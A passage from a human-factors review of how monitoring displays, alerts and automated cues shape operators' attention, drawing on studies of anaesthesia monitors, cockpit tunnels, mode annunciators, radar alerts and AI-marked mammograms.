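Anaesthetists have a similar monitoring task, with many numbers to check and little time for each. A group at University Hospital Zurich developed an integrated monitor, Visual Patient, that shows the patient as an animated figure. For example, the figure's skin turns blue as oxygen saturation falls. In *The Mechanisms Responsible for Improved Information Transfer in Avatar-Based Patient Monitoring*, Tscholl, Rössler and colleagues (2020) tracked the eyes of 32 anaesthesia providers as they viewed this monitor and a conventional one for 3 or 10 seconds at a time.

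*Situation Awareness-Oriented Patient Monitoring with Visual Patient Technology* reports that participants looked at more vital signs with the figure than with the conventional monitor, and that the difference was larger in the 3-second views. This is plausibly because, as the review explains, a person at arm's length can read numbers only within an area about 2 centimetres across, so reading a conventional monitor takes many separate looks. Part of the difference may also come from how looks were counted, if one look at the figure's body counted as a look at several vital signs.

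Reading text can take up much of the time available. In *The Visual Patient Avatar ICU Facilitates Information Transfer of Written Information*, 25 nurses and 25 physicians viewed both kinds of monitor. They looked longest at the area showing the patient's installations on the conventional monitor, with medians of 2.1 to 2.5 seconds. *Visual Attention of Anesthesia Providers in Simulated Anesthesia Emergencies* reports that in earlier computer-based studies, clinicians retrieved more vital signs from the animated figure, with more confidence and a lower perceived workload.

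These results support integration for a quick overview. But the figure's developers also ran the tests, and participants in the short views only had to look at the monitor. An anaesthetist in an operating theatre has other work and may not look for several minutes. The figure also shows the patient's state, which reflects the state of a machine only indirectly.

*Novel Interface Designs for Patient Monitoring Applications in Critical Care Medicine* describes an integrated display by Michels and colleagues that comes closer to showing automation status. It combines data from the patient monitor, the ventilator and the infusion pumps. The layout follows the flow of gases and drugs through the body, with breathing on the left and circulation, drug delivery and fluids further to the right. Clinicians can therefore compare what the machines deliver with how the patient responds. According to the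 review, the number of variables may look overwhelming at first, which is the usual risk of merging all related data.

### The flight-path tunnel

A flight-path tunnel, or "highway in the sky", is an integrated display because it shows the aircraft's sideways and vertical position relative to the route in one picture. In the version that Iani and Wickens tested in *Factors Affecting Task Management in Aviation* (2007), green boxes 300 feet apart formed the tunnel over a computer-drawn view of the terrain. A symbol marked where the aircraft would be in five seconds, and the pilot kept this symbol inside a white box that moved along the route.

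Pilots who flew with the tunnel were on average 15 metres from the route, compared with 203 metres for those who received the same guidance as written headings and altitudes below a similar view of the terrain. Few display changes produce an improvement this large. The proximity compatibility principle predicts this improvement, since steering along a curved descending route requires the pilot to combine heading, altitude and position continuously.

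The drawback is that pilots may keep looking at the tunnel when they should be looking elsewhere. The studies that Wickens and colleagues pooled suggest this. Pilots missed 55% of wholly unexpected outside events with a tunnel and 33% without one, but some of those studies tested only one of the two displays.

In *Display Compellingness*, a review for the FAA, Wickens and Yeh (2018) cite a better comparison. Wickens and Alexander (2009) brought together seven simulator studies that compared a tunnel over synthetic terrain with conventional instruments, both on the panel. The pilots occasionally met a hazard outside, typically a blimp or an unmanned aircraft, that did not appear on any of their navigation displays. They missed 52% of these hazards with the tunnel and 28% with conventional instruments. One of the studies recorded eye movements, which suggested that pilots with the tunnel missed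 more because they spent more time looking at it.

The two sets of figures are similar, but they probably share some data, because both analyses draw on experiments by Alexander and Wickens. The seven studies paired the tunnel with realistic terrain, so either one may have held the pilots' attention. Hooey, Wickens and colleagues reported that data-link displays and graphical route displays also made abnormal events harder to detect, so the problem is not unique to tunnels.

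A tunnel on a HUD has mixed effects. Wickens and Yeh describe a 2001 experiment by Fadden, Ververs and Wickens in which pilots with the tunnel detected other aircraft 11% more accurately than pilots with conventional HUD guidance, but took 1.3 seconds longer. They also took about 4 seconds longer to notice that the runway was out of line with the guidance, though this difference was only marginally significant. After landing, they seemed better at noticing a blocked turnoff, but there were too few such events to be sure.

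Wickens and Yeh stress that the drawback of a tunnel on the panel applies only to outside hazards that the cockpit displays do not show, and most traffic would appear on a separate traffic display. But that display helps only if pilots look at it. In a 2000 experiment by Olmos, Wickens and Chudy, which Wickens and Yeh also cite, an immersive three-dimensional view made pilots worse at detecting traffic on a separate traffic display.

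### Whether a cue breaks the absorption

Attentional tunnelling occurs when people attend to one display or task for too long and neglect events that need their attention. Iani and Wickens tested whether a more salient cue would overcome it. Forty pilots flew three approaches, and half of the pilots used the tunnel display. On the last approach, a storm on the cockpit's weather map changed direction about 45 seconds before the pilots had to choose between a short route and a detour. The storm moved too slowly for anyone to see the change as it happened. Half the pilots had only the map, while the others also heard an air traffic control message about a thunderstorm.

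After the flight, the experimenters asked the pilots whether they had noticed the change. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each cell said they had.

| Display | Map only | Map and spoken message |
|---|---|---|
| Written commands | 0% | 40% |
| Tunnel | 40% | 80% |

The tunnel apparently made pilots more likely to notice the storm. The spoken message raised the proportion who noticed it by 40 percentage points with either display, although the increase with the tunnel just missed statistical significance. The message also affected pilots' decisions, with 45% of those who heard it staying on the short, riskier route, compared with 75% of those who did not. It did not significantly disrupt their flying.

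So a spoken cue can get the attention of pilots who are following a tunnel, but the experiment is a weak test of whether it can do so when they are absorbed in the tunnel, because these pilots did not seem to be. The cue also did more than attract attention, since the controller told the pilot to take the other approach when the storm was severe. The noticing rates are based on what pilots remembered afterwards, and a pilot who had heard about a storm may have been more inclined to recall seeing it turn.

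Iani and Wickens suggest that their result differs from the earlier ones because watching the weather was part of the pilots' job, whereas the events in other studies were complete surprises, and because the weather was on a cockpit display instead of outside. They also suggest that the tunnel made flying easier and left pilots with more attention for the map.

The comparison display probably contributed as well. Pilots using it were busy, since they had to read written commands and still strayed 200 metres from the route, and *A Comparison of Compellingness Versus Difficulty in Attentional Tunneling Effects* identifies task difficulty as a separate influence on attentional tunnelling. A tunnel display can make the task easier while its appearance makes it harder for the pilot to look away. Which effect is larger may depend on how hard the pilot would have to work without the tunnel.

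### What makes a display compelling

Wickens and Yeh call a display compelling if it draws attention away from other tasks and displays. They associate this with realism, motion, colour, an immersive three-dimensional view and a head-up position. Iani and Wickens point out that the term can easily become circular if researchers call a display compelling because people fail to look away from it, and then say people fail to look away because it is compelling. Researchers can avoid the circularity by naming the feature in advance and comparing displays with and without it.

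Wickens and Yeh found surprisingly few studies that did so, and looking longer was not always harmful. In a 2018 study, airline crews taxied in low visibility with an electronic map. When the map showed their own aircraft as a moving symbol, captains, but not first officers, looked at it much more, almost as much as they looked outside. The crews still taxied just as well and responded just as fast when the symbol failed unexpectedly. Wickens and Yeh conclude that the captains looked at the map because it was useful and made their position easier to find.

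Realism seems more dangerous when it makes information look better than it is. In an experiment by Beringer and Ball, pilots with a sharper weather picture flew further into bad weather, although weather data of this kind could be up to 12 minutes old. In another, by Yeh and Wickens, people relied more on automated cues to danger when the terrain behind the cues looked more realistic, even though the cues were not fully reliable. Drawing an automated system's output into a convincing picture may therefore make operators less likely to question that output.

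*Attentional Tunneling and Task Management* (Wickens, 2005) lists fault management and complacency about automation, as well as displays, as causes of tunnelling. In a 2004 technical report on their experiment, Iani and Wickens give the example of an airliner that crashed in the Everglades in 1972. The crew became so absorbed in a faulty landing gear indicator that they failed to notice a gradual descent, and 99 people died. The indicator was not a particularly compelling display, so even a plain cockpit would not have prevented the accident.

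Wickens and Yeh propose a rating scale for pilots to judge whether a new display is compelling after flying with it in a simulator, ideally alongside a baseline display. This would be easier than staging surprises, since each pilot can be surprised only once. But pilots cannot rate how a display affected their response to events they never noticed, so the scale could supplement a detection test but not replace it.

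### Choosing what to merge

A designer can start by listing the questions operators need to answer and the values each answer requires. The table does this for an airliner. Its display arrangements follow from the evidence above, but pilots would still have to test them.

| Pilot's question | Information needed | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the aircraft following its route? | Position, heading, altitude and route | Merge in one picture |
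| Is the automation controlling the airspeed? | Airspeed and automation status | Put the status on the airspeed |
| Will the descent start on time? | Active mode and planned descent point | Put the status at the descent point |
| What exactly is the airspeed? | Airspeed alone | Keep a separate readout with space around it |

Merging suits the first question because the pilot has to combine the values continuously. When the autopilot is engaged, the pilot no longer steers and needs the merged picture less, but the picture may still attract attention that should go to traffic. A designer could simplify the tunnel while the autopilot is flying, leaving enough to show a departure from the route. If a hazard can appear outside without appearing on any cockpit display, the crew also needs a clear rule about who looks out of the window.

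Status marks are suited to showing whether the automation is controlling a particular value. Designers should use few of them, because each one clutters a number that pilots also have to read on its own. Where there is no room for a mark, a shared colour can link the status to the value. The full mode name should stay in its usual place, since a border cannot show which of two altitude-holding modes is active.

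Designers should keep the automation's output separate from the evidence operators use to check it. When the conflict-detection aid in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment failed, the controllers could still find the conflict on the radar. If a display merged the aid's output with the radar so that only flagged aircraft stood out, a missed conflict would look like safe traffic. The prediction can appear next to the aircraft it concerns, as long as the controller can read every aircraft's position and altitude without it.

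## Making changes in automation state more noticeable

Moving an indicator or attaching it to other data makes it easier to check, but the operator still has to look at the right time. A designer can instead make the change itself attract the operator's eyes. On Boeing airliners, a green box appears around the new mode name on the annunciator when the automation changes mode, and on the 777 the box disappears after ten seconds. Even so, Boeing researchers reported in 2004 that pilots miss 30–40% of these changes, according to AeroSafety World (2008).

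### What makes a change stand out

People's eyes tend to go to things that appear suddenly, move, or differ from their surroundings in colour or brightness. Imbert, Hodgetts and colleagues (2014), in *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications*, cite laboratory experiments in which each of these features drew attention involuntarily. They add that people concentrating on something else can still miss a sudden new object.

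A change is most visible while it is happening. A new symbol causes a brief flicker, which the visual system detects easily. If the operator is looking away at that moment, or something else on the screen flashes, the operator misses the flicker and sees only the new state. Psychologists call this failure to notice the change "change blindness". A pilot who was looking out of the window when VNAV ALT appeared would later see an ordinary mode name, with nothing to mark it as new once the green box had gone.

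A change is also easier to notice when it contrasts with its surroundings. A blinking symbol stands out among steady ones but much less among others that blink. On a primary flight display, the airspeed and altitude scales move for much of the flight, so a small box appearing above them stands out less than it would if they were still.

Changes are also harder to notice the further they are from where a person is looking. People see less detail and colour there, though they remain fairly good at detecting movement. According to Imbert and colleagues, people perceive green very poorly at 30 degrees from the point of gaze but can still distinguish yellow well. People absorbed in a demanding task take in even less from the edge of their vision.

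Clutter has a similar effect. *Now you see it, now you don't* (2018) reports that pilots were typically seven seconds slower to detect changes, and made more errors, when using a synthetic vision display, which shows computer-drawn terrain behind the flight data. That delay would use up most of the time the 777's green box is visible.

Operators' expectations can increase or reduce these effects. In *Great expectations* (2013), participants did a manual tracking task while watching for alerts at the edges of the display. They missed more alerts, and detected the rest more slowly, in places where alerts seldom appeared. Clutter and eccentricity also impaired detection more in those places. A designer therefore cannot judge a cue by its brightness and size alone. The same flash may work well where operators are used to seeing alerts but badly elsewhere, which is a good reason to show mode changes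 in one place.

### Why pilots miss the green box

Nikolic, Orr and Sarter investigated the green box in a 2004 experiment, to which Wickens and colleagues later fitted the N-SEEV model. Imbert and colleagues cite the 2004 work as evidence that a new item may attract less attention when its colour resembles the background or when other things on the display are moving. Both conditions are common in a cockpit. Other items on the display are also green, and the flight data beside the annunciator move most when the aircraft is climbing, descending or turning, which is when many mode changes occur.

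Even if the box does not attract the pilot's eyes, a pilot who happens to glance at the annunciator while the box is displayed can see that the mode has just changed. At the 747 pilots' average rate of glancing, this would happen for about 46% of changes if the box lasted ten seconds, 85% if it lasted 30 seconds and 98% if it lasted a minute.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that pilots glance at random times, whereas real glances come in clusters. A longer-lasting box would also do little for pilots who weren't going to look. In experiments on inattentional blindness, people were only slightly more likely to notice an unexpected object when it stayed on the screen two or three times as long, and those who noticed it generally did so near where it first appeared. When modes change in quick succession, several boxes would be visible at once, and the pilot could not tell which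 change was the latest. Removing each box once the pilot acknowledges it would solve this, but would add another button to press during a busy approach.

Pilots who notice the box may still misunderstand the mode it shows. A typical airliner has about 25 thrust, lateral and vertical modes. Boeing researchers quoted in AeroSafety World found that some pilots wrongly assume that every vertical navigation mode takes its altitude targets from the flight plan, and a more conspicuous box would not correct that.

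### Borders that stay on

The green borders that mark values under automatic control avoid two of these problems, because they stay on and surround numbers that pilots look at often. The 2018 test of the borders gave no detection rates, but *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot’s Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020) reports some. It also had 20 participants doing the same tasks, so it is probably a further analysis of the same experiment, limited to one landing.

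In this scenario, the aircraft was about seven nautical miles from the runway at Gatwick when the automation began a series of changes that pilots would probably not expect. The autopilot disengaged, the lateral and vertical modes changed, and finally the autothrottle switched off. Participants watched a recording of the instruments with and without the borders.

| Average per participant | Without borders | With borders |
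|---|---|---|
| Mode changes called out | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Number of fixations | 73.6 | 81.9 |
| Length of each fixation | 0.46 s | 0.39 s |
| Pupil size (eye tracker's units) | 93.2 | 86.6 |
| Size of eye movements (eye tracker's units) | 1.92 | 1.77 |

All the differences are statistically significant except the one in eye movement size. The printed p-value for the callouts (.023) doesn't match the other statistics, which imply a value far below .001, but the result is significant either way. The scenario contains six label changes. If the researchers counted all six, participants reported 58% of them without the borders and 80% with the borders.

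That is a large improvement, but reporting mode changes was half of the task and, as in the 2018 test, participants did not have to understand them. Their flying experience ranged from 40 to 11,000 hours, so airline pilots may respond differently.

The eye measures give some idea of how the borders helped. Participants looked for about as long with the borders as without them (about 32 and 34 seconds, multiplying the average number of fixations by their average length), but in more and shorter glances. Their gaze was concentrated on the bordered values, whereas without the borders it was spread widely around the annunciator. With the borders, participants may have watched the speed and altitude, which they had to report anyway, and read the mode names when a border appeared or disappeared.

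If so, the borders helped mainly because a border appearing was a second, larger cue in a better position. But participants could also have noticed missed changes later by checking which values still had borders. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because each border appeared when the mode changed and then stayed. A designer could separate them by testing borders that vanish after ten seconds. If participants still detected changes as well, permanent borders would be unnecessary clutter, at least for noticing changes.

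### Moving alerts on a radar screen

Air traffic controllers have to notice alerts on a much larger screen. Imbert and colleagues tested five alert designs with 30 air traffic control specialists, most of them engineers and five of them controllers. Each participant guided an aircraft along a route on a 30-inch screen and clicked on any other aircraft that had an alert. Every alert appeared more than 15 degrees from the guided aircraft. Each participant saw eight alerts of each design, or 240 per design across all participants, and had about 20 seconds to respond to each alert.

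| Design | What appeared | Alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Steady orange-red text in the aircraft's label | 20 |
| Colour-Blink | Coloured text that blinked, 0.8 seconds on and 0.2 seconds off | 21 |
| Box-Animation | Four yellow chevrons moving outwards around the label once a second, with coloured text | 0 |
| Shadow-Mask | Darkening of the rest of the screen, then vibration of the aircraft's symbol | 0 |
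| Halo | Circles shrinking from the guided aircraft towards the one with the alert | 0 |

French controllers had been using the two text designs since 1999, with the blinking one for urgent conflicts. Participants missed more than 8% of the alerts with each text design and took more than twice as long to respond as with the moving designs, a difference of about three seconds. The two most intrusive designs, Shadow-Mask and Halo, made participants less accurate at guiding their own aircraft, but the chevrons did not. Imbert and colleagues therefore recommend the chevrons.

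Surprisingly, participants missed the blinking text as often as the steady text. Milburn and Mertens (1997), in a report for the FAA, noted that several sources considered blinking targets more alerting than steady ones. The MIDAS scoring rules also give repeated flashing the highest salience score, so an analyst who used them would have ranked the blinking text well above the steady text.

Milburn and Mertens surveyed advice on a target's size, colour, shape, brightness contrast, blink frequency and the proportion of time it is lit. The blinking text in Imbert's experiment was small and lit for four-fifths of the time, so only a few characters disappeared briefly with each blink. The chevrons moved over a larger area and changed speed. They were also yellow, which is easier to see in peripheral vision than red. Because the chevrons differed from the blinking text in motion, size and colour,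 we can't tell from the experiment which difference mattered most. A larger blinking symbol with equal on and off times might have done better.

An alert's distance from the guided aircraft had a smaller effect than one might expect. Participants responded more slowly to alerts more than about 23 degrees away, but missed fewer of them (18, compared with 23 of the closer alerts). These results do not show that distance is harmless, because even the closer alerts were well outside central vision, and participants were not always looking at the guided aircraft.

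These miss rates are probably lower than they would be at work. Participants knew that alerts would come, received one about every 30 seconds, and were told to deal with alerts before the guiding task. A controller who sees real conflict alerts far less often could easily miss the steady text more often. Zero misses in 240 trials is also consistent with a true miss rate of around 1%.

### Prompting one look or encouraging regular checks

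After the radar experiment, participants said they saw the text alerts only when they happened to scan the screen. Steady text therefore depends on operators scanning the screen regularly, while the moving chevrons could make them look when they otherwise would not have. But a cue that draws the operator's eye does not necessarily make the operator check the indicator more often at other times.

Wu and Feit (2024), in *Enhancing Saliency Prediction in Monitoring Tasks*, measured what happens after the first look. Participants monitored four simulated delivery drones and pressed a key when one got into a critical situation. In half of these situations, the icon for the problem turned yellow. Participants also had to keep track of all the drones, because the experimenters stopped the task at random times to ask about them. Usable data came from 28 participants.

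Participants looked at the problem sooner when the icon was highlighted, on average about a second after the highlight appeared. After four seconds, some of their attention had already moved elsewhere. The highlight did not significantly change how many times they looked at that area, how long they looked, or how often they came back. This is a good result for an alert, because participants found the problem sooner and then went on monitoring the other drones.

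A highlight like this works only if the system detects the problem. The simulation's software had the start time of each critical situation, but automation that fails to detect a conflict or an obstacle cannot highlight it. Operators can catch such omissions only by checking the evidence themselves.

A brief cue adds almost nothing to those checks. If a mode changes once in an hour of cruise, a ten-second box is visible for 0.3% of the time, and the annunciator is otherwise as inconspicuous as before. In the worked example for the SEEV model, increasing a gauge's salience doubled its share of looks, but this assumed that the gauge was more salient all the time. Constant flashing would be tiresome and would make it harder for operators to see when something had changed.

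Designers can get operators to check an indicator more regularly by making each look easier, as in the earlier sections, or by giving them a better reason to look. They can also use an eye tracker to remind operators only when they have gone too long without looking at an indicator. The time allowed between looks should depend on how long the operator has to catch a failure.

Once operators have noticed an indicator, they need to find out what has happened. Pankok and Kaber (2014) tested a prototype cockpit traffic display in which the icons of high-risk aircraft blinked or changed colour and text gave the aircraft's velocity. The same combination would suit a mode change, with movement to attract the pilot's eyes and a few words to explain the consequence, such as "will not descend".

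### Sound and touch

Operators can hear a sound wherever they are looking. According to the theory that people process sights and sounds partly separately, a sound also competes less with visual tasks than another visual signal would. A sound played at the same moment as a visual change can make the change easier to find among other moving items, although the sound gives no clue to where the change is.

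*Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026) tested adding sound to visual alerts in a simulated military command centre. Thirty-five cadets and student veterans protected a convoy using information from three 70-inch screens and a tabletop display. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map. If a participant missed an important event, such as the loss of a drone, or saw it but did not act promptly, the system displayed a message or a blinking red box. In one of the two trials, it also played a beep and a spoken message.

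Participants noticed 64.3% of the events before the system gave any cue in the trial with sound, compared with 45.8% in the trial without it. This is surprising because the sound played only after a participant had failed to notice or act on an event, so it could not have directed anyone to the events in these figures. Jei and colleagues suggest that the sounds made participants more alert, though they did not measure alertness. Participants may also have learned from the sounds that they were missing events and started checking the map more often. In that case, a cue for individual events would have improved regular monitoring as well. Or a sound for one event may have drawn their eyes to the map just as another occurred.

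The system intervened about equally often with and without sound. Participants missed about 18 percentage points fewer events with sound, so the similar intervention rates suggest that they responded too slowly to most of the additional events they noticed. Jei and colleagues conclude that a better aid would also recommend what to do. The intervention rates do not show whether participants chose to use the aid, because they did not decide when it appeared.

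Participants' overall score, which combined the convoy's condition, the mission time and the reporting of late strikes, was about 9 points higher out of 100 with sound. The evidence for this difference is weaker than the evidence that sound improved noticing. The difference only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers had selected the statistical model's terms by how well they fitted the data, which tends to make results look more certain than they are.

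Sound can also convey a state continuously, for example through a tone whose pitch follows a value. Li and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider in which continuous sounds informed operators about a task they were monitoring but interfered with their other tasks. Pilots need to hear each other and the radio, so a designer would need a strong reason to add a continuous sound to a cockpit.

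Designers use touch much less than sight or sound, although it leaves the eyes and ears free. *Cognitive Response Efficiency Under Varying Audiovisual Display Modalities of Flight Deck Warnings* (2025) notes that vibration carries only a small part of the warning information pilots receive. The stick shaker, for example, vibrates the control column when the aircraft is close to a stall. This works because the vibration has one meaning and occurs on the control the pilot needs to move. Vibration would be a poor way to distinguish 25 modes, but it could prompt the pilot to look at the annunciator.

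Most mode changes are routine, and a sound or vibration for each would soon become a nuisance. These cues suit changes that the pilot did not request and has little time to correct, such as the autothrottle disconnection in the Bristol takeoff. For VNAV ALT in cruise, a visual cue that stays until the pilot has dealt with it would probably be enough.

### Lights and uncertainty displays in cars

When a driver is looking at a tablet, a light at the edge of vision can be more useful than a symbol on the instrument cluster, if the light doesn't rely on colour. A driver looking 30 degrees away could easily miss a steering wheel rim turning from green to red. A sudden increase in brightness, or a band of light that moves along the rim, should be easier to notice.

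Such a light can signal a change, but because it is only on or off, it gives drivers little reason to check the automation between changes. An uncertainty display shows how confident the system is that it can handle the current situation, for example with a bar whose length varies or a light that pulses faster as confidence falls. In the SEEV model, this increases expectancy because the indicator gives drivers new information during normal driving. In the study by Nkusi and colleagues, drivers who regularly met the limits of their system looked at the instrument cluster more than the others did, which is consistent with this idea.

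An uncertainty display can be no more accurate than the system's estimate of its own uncertainty. If the car in Nkusi and colleagues' study had not recognised the construction barrier, the display could have shown high confidence all the way to the barrier, and a driver who had learned to rely on it would have had even less reason to watch the road. If the display instead reported uncertainty at every faded lane marking, drivers would see many changes that required no action and might stop checking it.

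A developer should therefore test an uncertainty display with failures that follow a drop in the system's confidence and with failures in which confidence stays high. Drivers should respond sooner to the first kind without responding later to the second. The developer should also record drivers' looks at the road, since a constantly changing display could draw their eyes away from traffic.

### Lists of recent changes

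Operators miss even a good visual cue if it appears while their attention is away from the display. Participants in the command-centre experiment had to leave their displays twice in each trial, solve unrelated problems, and make a decision as soon as they returned. Pilots and controllers face similar interruptions without leaving their seats, such as a long radio call. When they look back at the display, the movement that would have attracted their eyes is over.

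A change-history list records what has changed and when, so that the operator can catch up without remembering the earlier state. An entry might read "10:42, vertical mode changed to VNAV ALT, automatic". A pilot who read this 20 minutes later could still correct the mode before the planned descent. Unlike the current mode name alone, the list shows that the mode is new and that the automation selected it.

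The list has to be short to be useful. A record of every mode change on a flight would make the important one hard to find among dozens that went as planned. The designer could show only changes the operator did not request, with the newest first, and let the operator remove each entry after reading it. If the list drops old entries automatically, it should keep any whose consequences are still to come. A change to VNAV ALT, for example, matters until the aircraft reaches its descent point, however long ago the change happened.

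A list is another indicator that operators have to look at, so they can neglect it as they do the annunciator. It is most promising when operators already know they need to catch up, such as after an interruption or a handover. It is of little use for a failure that needs a response within seconds, and it cannot show a change that should have happened but did not.

### Rules on colour and flashing

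Regulations restrict how designers can use the most conspicuous colours in cockpit displays. Section 25.1322 of the US airworthiness rules for large aircraft, as adopted in 2010, reserves red for warnings, which require an immediate response. Amber or yellow is reserved for cautions, which require immediate awareness and a later response. Advisory alerts can be any colour except red or green. The rule also limits other uses of red, amber and yellow so that these uses do not weaken real alerts.

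A routine mode change is not an alert in this sense, so it can have a green box. But copying the yellow chevrons from the radar experiment into a cockpit would give mode changes the colour of a caution, even though they usually need no response. It would be safer to copy the chevrons' size and movement and choose another colour.

The FAA's Advisory Circular 25-11B also advises against relying on colour alone and recommends that each colour keep a consistent meaning. A box that appears around a mode name follows the first recommendation because a pilot who cannot make out its colour can still see the change from its shape.

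Section 25.1322 requires warnings and cautions to attract attention through at least two senses, for instance with a light and a sound, but it does not require visual alerts to flash. This fits the evidence from the radar screen, where blinking text was no better than steady text, and from the command centre, where people noticed more when there was sound. The requirement does not cover ordinary mode changes, so a silent visual cue can meet the rules even for a change that pilots often miss.

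FAA guidance compiled by the US Department of Transportation (2013) recommends placing annunciations that pilots may need to notice immediately in their forward or primary field of view, and visual alerts where both pilots can easily identify them. The mode annunciator is already placed this way, but pilots still miss many of its changes.

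## When a salient cue draws attention away from other events

A cue that draws an operator's eyes to one place draws them away from everywhere else. Often this is harmless because the operator deals with the cue and then looks around again, as people monitoring drones did in Wu and Feit's experiment. But sometimes the cue causes what researchers call attention capture, where operators miss an event the cue does not point to, even a more important one.

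A salient cue can draw attention away from other events in three ways. It may keep the operator's eyes in one spot while something happens elsewhere. It may lead the operator to notice only things that look like what it marks. Or the operator may assume the cues mark every event and not search elsewhere. Designers need to know which is happening, because a shorter or dimmer cue lets the operator look away sooner but does not help one who believes the automation has checked everything.

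### Noticing only what one is looking for

In *The Better to See*, Wood (2020) reviews experiments in which people follow one group of moving shapes and ignore another. For example, an unexpected object might cross the screen while they follow white letters among black ones. People routinely notice the object if it is white and almost never if it is black. Similar experiments have found the same pattern with shape and with categories of meaning.

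Designers cannot assume that a hazard will attract attention because it is unusual. When Wood varied the colours of the shapes that participants ignored, participants missed nearly all the unexpected objects, including those in colours that had not appeared before. When Wood instead varied the colours of the shapes they followed, participants seldom noticed an unexpected object unless it matched the colour they were following at that moment.

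Whether people notice an unexpected object also depends on its position. In another of Wood's experiments, participants played a game in which they carried objects across the screen while avoiding hazards. They tended to notice unexpected objects close to their own figure, where a collision was most likely. They noticed far fewer a short distance away, even though the objects were a colour that appeared nowhere else in the game.

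*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes a study showing that experts are also affected. In the study, 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times larger than the average nodule, and about 83% of the radiologists did not notice it. The article suggests that AI could help by highlighting every abnormality in an image. But software built to find nodules would probably not mark a gorilla either, and its marks would give the radiologist another reason to look only for nodules.

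None of these experiments used automated cues; participants knew what to look for from their instructions or task. An automated cue could plausibly have the same effect. An air traffic controller who responds to yellow chevrons all day may come to look for them, but no chevrons will appear on a conflict that the software fails to detect.

### Arrows that point to targets

In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) measured how much a cue draws attention away from something more important nearby. Sixteen people, half of them military, sat in a room with hilly terrain projected on the walls around them. They wore glasses that simulated a helmet-mounted display, which works like a HUD but moves with the head. They had to find camouflaged tanks, soldiers and land mines while watching a growing bar on the display and pressing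 a button when it passed a marker.

An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines. When the target came into view, a lock-on symbol replaced the arrow. The soldiers and the other mines had no cue. About one search in ten also included an uncued nuclear device. The experimenters told participants that reporting this device took priority over everything else, and they made it contrast more with the terrain than the other targets did.

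The cues helped participants find the cued targets. But participants were less likely to detect the nuclear device when the other target in the scene had a cue, despite the device's importance and higher contrast. The experimenters called the device "unexpected", but participants had practised with it and knew it might appear. People would presumably be even more likely to miss a hazard that nobody had mentioned.

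However, the arrow may have reduced detection by shortening the search rather than by holding attention. Participants reported only one object per search, so a cue that led them quickly to a tank gave them less time to come across the device by chance. If people without a cue scanned the scene in random order and reported whichever object they found first, they would find the device first in half of the searches. With an arrow leading straight to the tank, they would find the device only if it was on the way. If this explains the result, changing the arrow's appearance would help little, and a rule to keep searching after dealing with a cued target would help operators more.

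The position of the symbols also affected how often participants detected the nuclear device. For half of the participants, the arrow and lock-on symbol stayed in one place on the display. For the others, the arrow moved around the edge of the view and the lock-on symbol lay over the target, as conformal symbols do. The second group detected the device more often, perhaps because a symbol on the target keeps people's eyes on the terrain instead of making them look back and forth between a fixed symbol and the scene. Each group had only eight people, so the difference needs confirming.

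Yeh (2000), in *Attention and Trust Biases in the Design of Augmented Reality Displays*, varied the reliability of the cues. *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention*, which appears to report the same experiment, gives the two levels as 100% and 75%. The cues again helped people find the cued targets and drew attention away from the unexpected ones. But when the cues were only partly reliable, people detected more of the unexpected targets that appeared alongside a cued object.

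This resembles the 1993 gauge experiment, in which people monitored better when the automation's reliability varied. People probably search more widely when they know a cue can be wrong. An instructor could encourage wider searching by showing operators the cases in which the cues fail. Yeh's experiment does not show whether such training would work as well as experiencing failures repeatedly.

Yeh also found that realistic terrain did not directly increase trust in the display. Its effects arose because targets were harder to see in a detailed scene. Misplaced trust may therefore explain less of the danger of realistic pictures than Wickens and Yeh suggest in their later review.

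More recent experiments have found a similar drawback. *Cueing Induced Inattentional Blindness* (2024) reports that task-relevant cues made people worse at searching for uncued targets, including in virtual reality. Irrelevant cues added clutter and sometimes also made people miss more targets.

### Marks on medical images

Radiologists use computer-aided detection software that marks suspicious areas of an image. In an eye-tracking experiment by Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), people who searched with such marks were more likely to miss unmarked targets and looked over less of the image. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, calls this over-reliance. Kunar and colleagues had earlier found that correct marks helped untrained people detect cancers in mammograms, but that people missed far more cancers when the mark was in the wrong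 place or absent.

People might stop searching unmarked images because these rarely contain a cancer, as in Kunar's 2022 experiment. Each participant saw 1,000 mammograms per condition, 100 of which contained a cancer. The software marked 60 of these cancers correctly, marked the wrong place for 20 and showed no mark for the other 20. It also marked 225 of the 900 healthy images. Of the 695 images without a mark, only 20 contained a cancer, so an unmarked image was healthy 97% of the time. Searching unmarked images only briefly is reasonable when time is short, but it can lead people to miss the 20 cancers.

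People miss more targets when targets are rare, even without software. Kunar describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People searching for rare targets give up sooner and need more evidence before they report one. Seeing no mark on an image could strengthen both tendencies.

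Current AI software can have the same effect on specialists. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the UK's breast screening programme to read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with it. For the 14 cancers that the software failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Having seen the cases before should, if anything, have helped the readers find these cancers the second time.

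The readers' eye movements changed much less. On the cancers the software had missed, they made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without it, a drop of about 6%. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers attribute the missed cancers to reduced search effort. But such a small change is unlikely to explain why readers found barely half as many of these cancers with AI, unless most of the skipped fixations would have landed on the cancers. Some readers may have seen a suspicious area and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

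The researchers deliberately included many AI failures. The software missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test, far more than a hospital would want from a screening aid. The drop from 71% to 39% shows what happens when the software misses a cancer, so the harm in practice depends on how often it misses one.

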